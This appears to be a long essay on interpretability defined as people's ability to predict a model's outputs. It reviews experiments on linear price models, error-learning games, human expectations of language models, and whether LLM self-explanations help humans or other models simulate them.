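None of the studies of doctors, data scientists and quiz players measured how well people with different expertise predict the same model's outputs. An ordinary forward simulation test, like the one with 20 new cases in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), could measure this. But a baseline matters more here, because experts match an accurate model more often just by being right more often. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, an expert 95% and a novice 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The expert would match the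 model on 86% of cases and the novice on 58%, even if neither knew anything about the model. Balancing the test cases, as Hase and Bansal did, would remove the expert's advantage from being right more often.

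## Whether predicting a model is enough to understand or correct it

All of these scores measure how often people correctly predict a model's output. Researchers disagree about whether interpretability consists entirely of this predictability or whether predictability is only one part of it.

In August 2025, Barbiero and colleagues equated interpretability with inference equivariance, a match between a person's predictions and the model's outputs. Five months later, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) revised this view, calling the ability to predict a model's output "essential (but not enough)" in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, another version of *Position*. They argue that a person could correctly predict many different models, some of which may lack properties she needs, so a match doesn't mean that she understands how the model works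 internally.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, argue that users' behaviour should define what is interpretable, rather than the modeller's intuition. They treat interpretability as a quantity that nobody can set or measure directly. Developers can change things that influence it, such as the number of inputs or whether users see the formula, and researchers can then measure its effects, such as how well people predict the model, follow it or catch its mistakes. Predicting the model is only one of these behaviours, and it may not correlate with the others.

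### What a match leaves open

Barbiero and colleagues illustrate their definition with a model that labels objects as even or odd. Its only inputs are whether an object is a 1 and whether it is red. It outputs "even" for a red object that isn't a 1 and for a non-red object that isn't a 1, and "odd" for a 1 that isn't red. Anyone who knows a little arithmetic can predict all three outputs.

The example doesn't include a red one. A model that outputs "odd" for every one would fit the three objects, and so would a model that outputs "odd" only for ones that aren't red. As with the last row of the XOR table, a person can predict the missing case only if she knows or assumes something about the model's structure, such as that it ignores colour.

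She may also predict the model correctly using a different rule from the model's. She checks whether the number is even, while the model may only check whether it is a one. If so, when someone adds a seven, she will predict "odd" and the model will output "even".

Someone who could predict the lender's score for every possible applicant would know how each fact affects the score, whatever calculation produced it. She might still not know how the scores would change if the lender altered one of the model's weights, and Barbiero and colleagues meant functional transparency to close that gap. The more practical reason prediction isn't enough is probably that nobody can check every input of a realistic model, so the evidence that a person can predict it always comes from a sample.

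### Estimating apartment prices with a model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, including its size, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. Most people also had help from a linear model. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and people saw either its output alone or its weights as well.

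The two-input model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers built an eight-input model that gave similar answers by keeping these three numbers and fitting weights for the other six facts. They rounded both models' outputs to the nearest $100,000 and, with one exception, used apartments for which the rounded outputs matched. The groups therefore differed only in how the model looked to them.

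In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then took a test on twelve more. For each apartment in the test, they guessed the model's output, saw the real output and gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group worked without a model. These are the average results for the ten ordinary apartments in the test:

| Model | Error in guessing its output | Gap between own estimate and its output | Error in own estimate |
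|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People predicted the two-input model best when they could see its weights (p < 0.001). People who saw eight weights made less accurate guesses than people who saw none. Even the best group was off by $132,000 on average, although the formula on their screen required only two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction, so many of them evidently didn't do the calculation.

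Predicting the model better didn't lead people to follow it more closely. The group that saw two weights deviated from the model's output about as much as the group with eight hidden weights (p = 0.5). Participants would have done better to follow the model, which was off by only about $180,000 on these apartments. The two-weight group reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference didn't recur in the second experiment.

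### Catching the model's large mistakes

The last two apartments in the test had unusual layouts. One, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom no matter how little space is left, so the two extra bathrooms raise the predicted price from $816,000 to $1,516,000. Both models rounded this to $1.5 million, which the researchers are confident is far too high. A linear model is easy to predict partly because each bathroom always adds the same amount, which is also why the prediction is wrong here.

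People who could see the weights were in a good position to notice this, but their estimates stayed closer to the model's. They averaged about $1.43 million, compared with about $1.30 million among people who couldn't see the weights (p = 0.003).

The other apartment was a real one, with one bedroom and two bathrooms in 750 square feet, that sold for $649,000. The models disagreed only on this apartment, with the two-input model predicting $1.2 million and the eight-input model $1.1 million. This time, the estimates of people who saw the weights weren't significantly closer to the model's prediction than those of people who hadn't seen them, but they were less accurate (p < 0.001). People who had no model made the most accurate estimates.

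The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused the first participants. The results were similar. People who saw the two weights guessed the model's output to within $12,000 on average, while the other groups were off by $20,000 to $26,000. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment.

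The third experiment gave a different result. This time 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices by themselves before they heard about any model. They then saw the model's output for each apartment and revised their estimates, without ever guessing what the output would be. The researchers measured how far people moved:

weight of advice = change in the person's estimate ÷ distance from her first estimate to the model's output

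Someone who changes their estimate from $1.0 million to $1.3 million after seeing an output of $1.5 million has moved 0.6 of the way to the output. The average was 0.64 for people who saw a model's two weights and 0.60 for people whose model had eight hidden weights, but the difference wasn't significant. Visible weights no longer made people worse at correcting the price of either unusual apartment.

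In a smaller trial, people saw the model after each estimate, and those who had seen the two-input formula began to make first estimates close to its outputs, even for apartments whose output they hadn't yet seen. They had presumably learned the weights and started using them. This helps people predict the model but makes its mistakes harder to catch, because they no longer have an independent estimate to compare with its output. The researchers therefore collected all the first estimates in advance.

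### Information overload and other explanations

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why the third experiment came out differently. The first is that people tend to stay close to a number they have just written down. In the first two experiments, that number was their guess at the model's output. People who saw the weights correctly guessed a high number for the three-bathroom apartment, while the others apparently assumed the model would allow for the odd layout and guessed lower. In the third experiment, the number was their own earlier estimate. The second reason is that the weights may have distracted people from the layout in the first two experiments, whereas in the third they had already studied it before the model appeared.

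The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the idea of distraction. It used only the two-input model and left out the guess. Half the participants saw a message warning them when an apartment might be an outlier. There were two unusual apartments, the one from before and another with three bathrooms in 350 square feet:

| Apartment | Model's output | Message | Average estimate, weights visible | Average estimate, weights hidden |
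|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.5 million | No | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet | $1.5 million | Yes | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.1 million | No | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.1 million | Yes | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less (p < 0.001 for both apartments). They hadn't made their own guesses first, so those can't explain the result. With the message, the difference wasn't significant for either apartment, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the detail on the screen had overloaded people's attention.

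That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. For the smaller apartment, the message reduced the gap from $110,000 to $50,000, so some of the effect may have remained. The visible version also added only a short sum to the screen, which is little information to cause overload. People may instead have taken the sum as a justification for the price and looked no further, and a warning would help with that too. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments didn't record how people reasoned.

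Every group used a linear model with nearly the same outputs, and people who couldn't see the weights had no reason to think it was linear. The experiments therefore test the effects of visible weights and the number of inputs, not linearity. The studies that compared trees with linear models come closer to testing the effect of model structure, but they didn't ask people to correct the models' mistakes.

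### Which behaviour should count

If behaviour defines interpretability, how interpretable the two-input model with visible weights was depends on which behaviour is measured. People predicted it better than any other version, followed it no more closely than the others, and corrected it less well than they corrected the version with hidden weights. This doesn't refute the view, because an unobserved quantity can affect two outcomes in opposite directions. But a developer who knew only that one model was "more interpretable" than another wouldn't know what to expect from its users. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues seem to accept this, since they say that developers can have many goals and should test whether a model meets them. That advice is sensible, and developers can follow it without settling what interpretability is.

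The result of a behavioural test also depends on the procedure. Showing people the model's weights made them worse at correcting it in the first experiment but not in the third, which used the same formula but had people do the steps in a different order. The result therefore applies to the model together with its screen and instructions, and a developer who changes any of these has to test again.

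The researchers benefited from the visible weights in a way their participants didn't. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after reading the weights and noticing that the model overvalued extra bathrooms. The readable formula helped them find this mistake because they were looking for one and had time to look, while the participants were estimating a price and had no particular reason to search for flaws. A regulator checking that a court's model doesn't use race is more like the researchers than the participants.

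### Predicting well and naming the wrong rule

People in the apartment experiments never had to say how the model worked. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues asked for both a prediction and a description. They showed 200 people a series of jagged curves, each with a highlighted section, and asked which of two classes an AI would choose. There was no real AI, and the class depended on whether the researchers had hidden a peak or a dip in the curve. Since the curves had other peaks and dips of about the same size, people needed the highlighting to find the right one.

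For one group, the highlighting marked exactly the right section. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that section. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the right section | Average accuracy | People who described the right pattern |
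|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Accuracy differed little between 70% and 55%, probably because most people in both groups scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

With perfect highlighting, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many others did no better than chance, a split the averages don't show. Of those 23, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a different one, such as a trend, and two found no pattern or described only the highlighting. Someone who guesses has a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right, so luck can't explain the 11 who predicted well without naming the pattern.

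Baer and colleagues suggest that these people may have learned to use the highlighting without forming an accurate picture of the rule, or may have been unable to put what they knew into words. The second explanation is easy to believe for an abstract shape on an unlabelled graph. Some of them may also have used a wrong rule that usually gives the right answer. For example, a peak begins with a rise, so a person who looks for a rise at the start of the highlighted section will often be correct. She would discover her mistake only on curves that rise there without forming a peak.

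In the group with 85% overlap, nine of the 17 people who described the right pattern still got fewer than 16 curves right. They may have known what to look for but looked in slightly the wrong place.

People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to how well they could predict the AI. In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% of people, respectively, agreed that they understood how the AI worked, though their predictions were barely better than guesses. A borrower who says she understands her lender's model, or even predicts a few of its decisions, may still be wrong about its reasons and could spend a year improving the wrong thing.

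### Learning where a model goes wrong

The simulated AI in that experiment was always right, so there were no mistakes to catch. Being able to predict a model isn't enough to catch its mistakes. For a yes-or-no question, a person who knows any two of the following can work out the third: the model's output, the right answer, and whether the model is wrong. Someone who predicts the output perfectly but has no idea of the right answer can't tell when the model is wrong. In the apartment experiments, people saw the output before they gave their final estimate, so they needed a better idea of the price, and being able to predict the output gave them no new information about that apartment.

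In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied people who had to learn when a model was wrong without being able to judge the cases themselves. In their online game, objects of different shapes, sizes and colours move along an assembly line, and a program called Marvin recommends whether to treat each one as defective. A player who accepts the recommendation gains 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 if it is wrong. She can also press a button that finds the right answer but earns nothing. If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting earns on average

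4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents

so it pays only when p is above 0.8. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so players could do well only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

Marvin was wrong about small circles, but one player took about 45 rounds to treat them all alike. She first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to distrust those, and then made another mistake on a red one.

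Players did better when Marvin's errors fitted one combination of features, such as red squares, than when they fitted two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally did worse when objects had more features. They also had trouble with less regular errors. Their choices improved with practice when Marvin was wrong about most objects of a certain kind and never about others, but stayed close to half right when it was wrong about 85% of that kind and 15% of the rest. This may partly reflect caution, since accepting a recommendation about "the rest" earned only 1 cent on average, with a 15% chance of losing 16, so a player who always pressed the button gave up little. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players, so the results describe the better ones.

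A model with a simple structure doesn't necessarily have simple errors, because the errors also depend on the right answers. Suppose the right answer is 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, and the model outputs 1 when at least one is on. The model is wrong only when both are on. If instead the model follows the exclusive-or rule and the right answer is 1 when at least one switch is on, the model is again wrong only when both are on. The student from *Position* can't represent the exclusive-or model, but she could easily learn when to distrust it.

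Knowing when a system fails can also help a person prevent the failure. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which researchers deliberately built weaknesses into AI agents in a combat game. One agent stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. A player who knew this could draw the enemies out of that corner before handing control to the agent. The paper suggests that people may achieve more with a simpler, more consistent AI than with a more capable one whose failures they can't anticipate.

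Learning how a system normally works may do less to help people deal with its errors. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter with an assistant that suggested sentences. The researchers put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions. Half the participants watched a video about how to use the assistant. The other half also learned how it generated and filtered its suggestions.

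The people who had learned how the assistant worked answered more questions about its workings correctly, but their letters contained more mistakes for their length (p < 0.05). In an exploratory analysis, they also accepted more of the faulty suggestions. Rismani and colleagues think these people may have trusted the assistant too much because they felt they understood it.

This is weak evidence that teaching people about a system does harm. The study was small, and an earlier trial with eight people had pointed the other way. The group that learned more also had fewer native English speakers (42% compared with 67%), though the researchers found no significant effect of native language on how many faulty suggestions people accepted. Most participants in both groups said they had noticed mistakes in the suggestions, so they already understood the assistant well enough to know that they should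 check its sentences, but they still had to do the checking.

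## Predicting language models, which have no simple structure

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each applicant's file and writes "approve" or "refuse". Even a fairly small language model may use ten billion weights to produce each token. At one multiplication a second, an applicant would need more than 300 years to work out the first token by hand. She can't use structural properties to predict the decision either, because nothing guarantees that the model's decisions are linear, additive, monotone or sparse. For example, paying off a debt or rewording a sentence might hurt her chances.

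A model's behaviour can still be simpler than its calculations. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether statistical predictors could forecast models' decisions from an estimate of their beliefs. The most capable models came close to a threshold rule, acting once a belief was strong enough, and the predictors stayed accurate when the subject or the framing changed. Less capable models were also more likely to act as a belief grew stronger, but the relationship was weak and noisy. So the strongest models may have more structure than their size suggests. But the applicant has neither an estimate of the model's beliefs nor a set of past decisions to fit a predictor to, so she has to rely on her experience of other people and whatever explanation the model gives her.

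### Expecting a person's pattern of abilities

Someone whose friend is fussy about correcting grammar will probably expect the friend to be good at constructing sentences too (the example is from MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people*). Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied whether people make the same kind of inference about language models. They call this inference the human generalisation function. It takes one question, the model's answer to it and a second question, and returns the probability a person assigns to the model answering the second question correctly.

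The researchers collected 18,972 examples online, with questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, chemistry and logic. Each participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. A program trained on their responses predicted that they would revise 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. It also predicted that a right answer to an easy question about colour would hardly affect people's expectations about a hard chemistry question, while a wrong answer would be more likely to change them.

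These inferences are sensible for a person but can fail for a language model. Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly worked out how much of their extra income people would spend, then got simple arithmetic wrong. It kept track of football players swapping positions in one question but not in another worded almost identically. Newer models make far fewer such mistakes, but a user who meets one may still draw the conclusion she would draw about a person.

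A more capable model can give worse results in use if people overestimate what it can do. In an example by Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees the first model fail at calculus gives it only arithmetic and never gets a wrong answer. If she sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus, she may trust it with all her mathematics and get many wrong answers.

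Their evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. They compared eight models by how well people's expectations, as estimated by the trained program, matched the models' successes and failures. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) when right and wrong answers counted equally. With weights suited to someone who relies on a model only when she is 99% sure it is right, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379) and the much smaller Alpaca scored highest (0.392). With those weights, the score is close to the average doubt people had about answers that turned out wrong. People therefore gave GPT-4's wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, and Alpaca's only a point or two less. The score also doesn't depend on how many wrong answers a model gave, and GPT-4 gave fewer.

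A smaller test gives better evidence that people's expectations are suited to predicting other people. Participants saw answers to chemistry and logic questions. They knew that some came from humans and some from AI, but not which. When they were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a human. Their confidence was less clearly related to the language models' performance.

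In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) proposed that people judge an AI's overall ability largely by its failures on tasks humans find easy and its successes on tasks humans find hard. In the paper's laboratory experiments, this distorted people's beliefs and could lead them to make poor decisions about when to use AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

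All of this concerns whether a model will be right, which is only part of predicting its output. A user who expects a wrong answer to a question with four options still has to guess which of the three wrong options the model will choose. Many requests also have no right answer.

### Predicting choices that have no right answer

In January 2025, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 Americans to make nine economic decisions and then predict how an AI chatbot would decide on behalf of a human user. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and participants earned a small bonus for each prediction within 10% of its average choice. These are the averages for five of the decisions:

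| Decision | People's own choice | People's prediction | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, if the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| How often to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| A number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the group's average | 51 | 49 | 24 |

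In every decision analysed, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. GPT-4o gave a stranger half its tokens but rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Few people would expect one person to do both, so knowing the model's choice in one game could easily mislead them about its choice in the other.

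People also expected GPT-4o to choose as they had chosen themselves. He and colleagues describe this with a formula:

prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (GPT-4o's choice − average human choice)

Someone with correct beliefs would have ρ = 0 and r = 1. For gifts out of 100 tokens, the estimates were about 0.35 for ρ and 0.20 for r. By this formula, a person who gives nothing predicts that GPT-4o will give 22 tokens, and a person who gives 50 predicts 40. GPT-4o actually gives 49 on average.

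How much people gave away also predicted their guesses about a 200-token version they had never played, so they weren't simply repeating their earlier answers. People with more experience of AI tools were no better at predicting.

In a follow-up, 300 other people predicted the choices of human participants. They relied on their own choices about as much as the people predicting GPT-4o had, but their average predictions were much more accurate (for example, 24 tokens when the true average was 20). This makes sense because a person's own choice is evidence about what other people do, but not about what GPT-4o does. He and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may behave more as people expect. They think people's tendency to project their own preferences will last longer, since people who want different things will make different predictions about the same model.

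### Asking for an explanation and changing the question

The applicant can ask the model why it refused her, rather than rely on what a person would do. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen et al., 2023) adapted counterfactual simulation to test such explanations. A language model answers a question and explains its answer. The experimenter then writes a related question, often with the help of another language model, and a person or a model predicts the first model's answer to it.

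Chen and colleagues measured accuracy only with the explanation, so their scores lack the baseline recommended in the first section. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also criticise some of the questions. In one example, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a person has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which isn't in the explanation.

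Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, changed questions in ways that resemble ordinary conversation. They replaced a word with a related one, changed a quantity ("Do all birds fly?" became "Do some birds fly?"), added background facts or altered an assumption behind the question. For comparison, they had three language models write new questions freely. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers, first without its explanations and then with them.

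With explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The accuracy gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. It was largest when the new question added background facts (from 76% to 82%) and close to zero for questions that language models wrote. When the new question changed an assumption, people were right only 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them. Both are worse than guessing, so people seem to have misunderstood how GPT-4 handles a changed assumption. An explanation of the original answer often doesn't address the change.

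Participants' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion people could apply to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled people instead. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to predict, wrongly, that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Hong and Roth also had two language models act as judges and make the same kind of prediction. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. Part of the weaker judge's gain may have come from answering more often. Without explanations, it was right on only 40.5% of the questions with added background, below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because it could decline to predict. On the questions that people had also seen, a judge's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the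 time.

### Reasoning, key sentences and single words

Besides asking a model to explain its answer, an experimenter can alter parts of the input, measure how much the output changes and turn the resulting weights into a sentence about what mattered most. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared these verbalised feature weights with explanations that models wrote themselves. They used three fairly small models and 1,204 pairs of questions, where the two questions in each pair were about the same Wikipedia passage. The judge was again a language model, GPT-5 mini. The table gives the range across the three models.

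| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The model's justification after it answered | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential parts of the passage, reworded by another language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
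| The most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Single words were almost useless, and adding them to a helpful sentence made it less helpful. Rewording the evidence made it more fluent but removed most of the benefit. The model's own reasoning helped most, but much of the information in it was about the passage rather than that particular model, as the first section described.

Some of the reasoning also came close to giving away the second answer, so the judge needed to know little else about the model to predict it. In one example, the judge had to predict how a model would answer a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, so the judge correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

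People may also misread a model's reasoning. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured which steps in a model's reasoning affected later steps, then asked people to identify those steps. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where people largely agreed, the majority answer was still right only 42% of the time. When an argument looks sensible, readers may assume that each step depends on the one that would justify it, as they would expect in a person's argument.

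### How much a model's explanation reveals about that model

The largest of these tests covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Mayne and colleagues used records from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. A model might read a description of a patient, decide whether the patient had heart disease and explain why. Five other language models then predicted its decision about another patient, both with and without seeing the explanation. The two descriptions differed in at most two facts. Both came from the same dataset, so the researchers avoided the strange combinations of facts that invented edits can produce.

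They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for instance, it adds nine of a possible 30 percentage points, a normalised gain of 30%. Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The gain was 6.0% on moral dilemmas and 42.8% on diabetes.

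To test whether a model has special knowledge of itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced its explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell in all five families, most for GPT-5 models (from 35.9% to 31.7%) and least for Gemma 3 models (from 35.0% to 33.2%). The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own decision-making. But the borrowed explanations still achieved between 88% and 95% of the gain from the models' own, so another capable model that had given the same answer could supply most of the benefit.

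*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical, and argues that self-explanations are unlikely to come from introspection. It also points out that a model can give different answers and explanations when given the same input twice. No explanation can make such a model perfectly predictable. Mayne and colleagues measured how much this mattered by running two models repeatedly. Always predicting each model's most likely answer would have achieved normalised gains of 77.8% and 91.0%, compared with 35.6% and 34.9% for the explanations. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the explanations' shortfall from 100%.

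The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because an explanation can help someone predict a model even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

Averages matter less to an applicant who receives a single explanation. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving it into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although its stated principle implied that it would again let the car continue.

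### Simulators that solve the task themselves

No people took part in the study by Mayne and colleagues, and language models did most of the predicting in both studies by Hong and Roth. Language models are much cheaper than volunteers, but in the experiments by Poché and colleagues, models used as predictors could score above 0.7 without seeing any examples or explanations.

Other results from the same experiments suggest that the simulators were mostly doing the classification task themselves. On film reviews, their predictions matched the true answer almost every time, regardless of what they had seen beforehand. Three of the four simulators agreed with one another on about 85% of their predictions. Telling them explicitly to simulate the model generally lowered their scores.

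The quality of the explanation often made little difference. In one dataset, a model had to infer people's professions from their biographies. To explain the class "dentist", one method listed words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. Simulators scored 0.712 on average with either method, even though the first explanation looks far more useful. Explanations helped most where the task itself was hard, such as telling anger from annoyance. Poché and colleagues conclude that simulators' knowledge of the task has a much larger influence than the explanations, but not that simulators ignore explanations.

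Hiding the names of the classes stops a simulator from giving the right label just by recognising a surgeon's biography, but only if the explanations don't reveal the names. If "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", the simulator has to work out from the examples and explanations what Class 0 means. Poché and colleagues tested a deliberately empty explanation that consisted only of the class name, and it beat every real method they tried. Once a simulator knows that Class 0 means "surgeon", it can go back to classifying biographies by itself, without learning anything about how the model does it. Poché and colleagues recommend including this empty explanation as a baseline whenever experimenters hide the names, so that a method gets no credit for merely revealing them.

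### When the simulator and the person have different hypothesis spaces

People could use that trick too. A more basic problem with replacing people with language models is that the models don't share people's expectations. In Vafa and colleagues' study, GPT-4 was poor at predicting when people would revise their beliefs, even when given ten examples. It scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. BERT, a much older and smaller model that the researchers had trained on thousands of human responses, scored 0.81.

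More capable models aren't necessarily more like people. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reports that language models became worse at explaining people's reading behaviour as they became better at predicting the next word. It attributes this to the models' vast training data and better memory. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* reports a similar result when models judged how hard tasks are for people. The models agreed with one another more than with the human data and consistently underestimated the difficulty.

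On the hypothesis-space view, this matters a great deal because inference equivariance is a relation between a model and a particular user, so replacing the user changes what the test measures. A simulator that knows about exclusive or might predict all four rows of the table correctly, and the experimenter would conclude that the system is easy to predict. But the student who can only add up the effects of two switches would still get the last row wrong. The experimenter can also underestimate how well people predict a system. The people who saw at a glance whether two arms were level had an advantage that a simulator might lack if it received the heights as text.

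The effort view leads to a similar warning, because a language model can read a 40-term explanation that a person would give up on. Hong and Roth found that explanations added about 31 percentage points for one judge, 15 for another and two for people, though the people saw only some of the explanations. This finding is consistent with either view. When experimenters report how useful an explanation is, they therefore have to say who or what it was useful to.

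Researchers can build simulators that behave more like people by training them on human responses, as Vafa and colleagues did, or by giving them human limits on memory and time, as in the cognitive model of people reading rules and weights. Both methods need data from people first. Using ordinary language models only to weed out bad explanations before testing the rest on people is also risky, because a simulator that already makes a confident prediction may ignore an explanation that would have helped a person.
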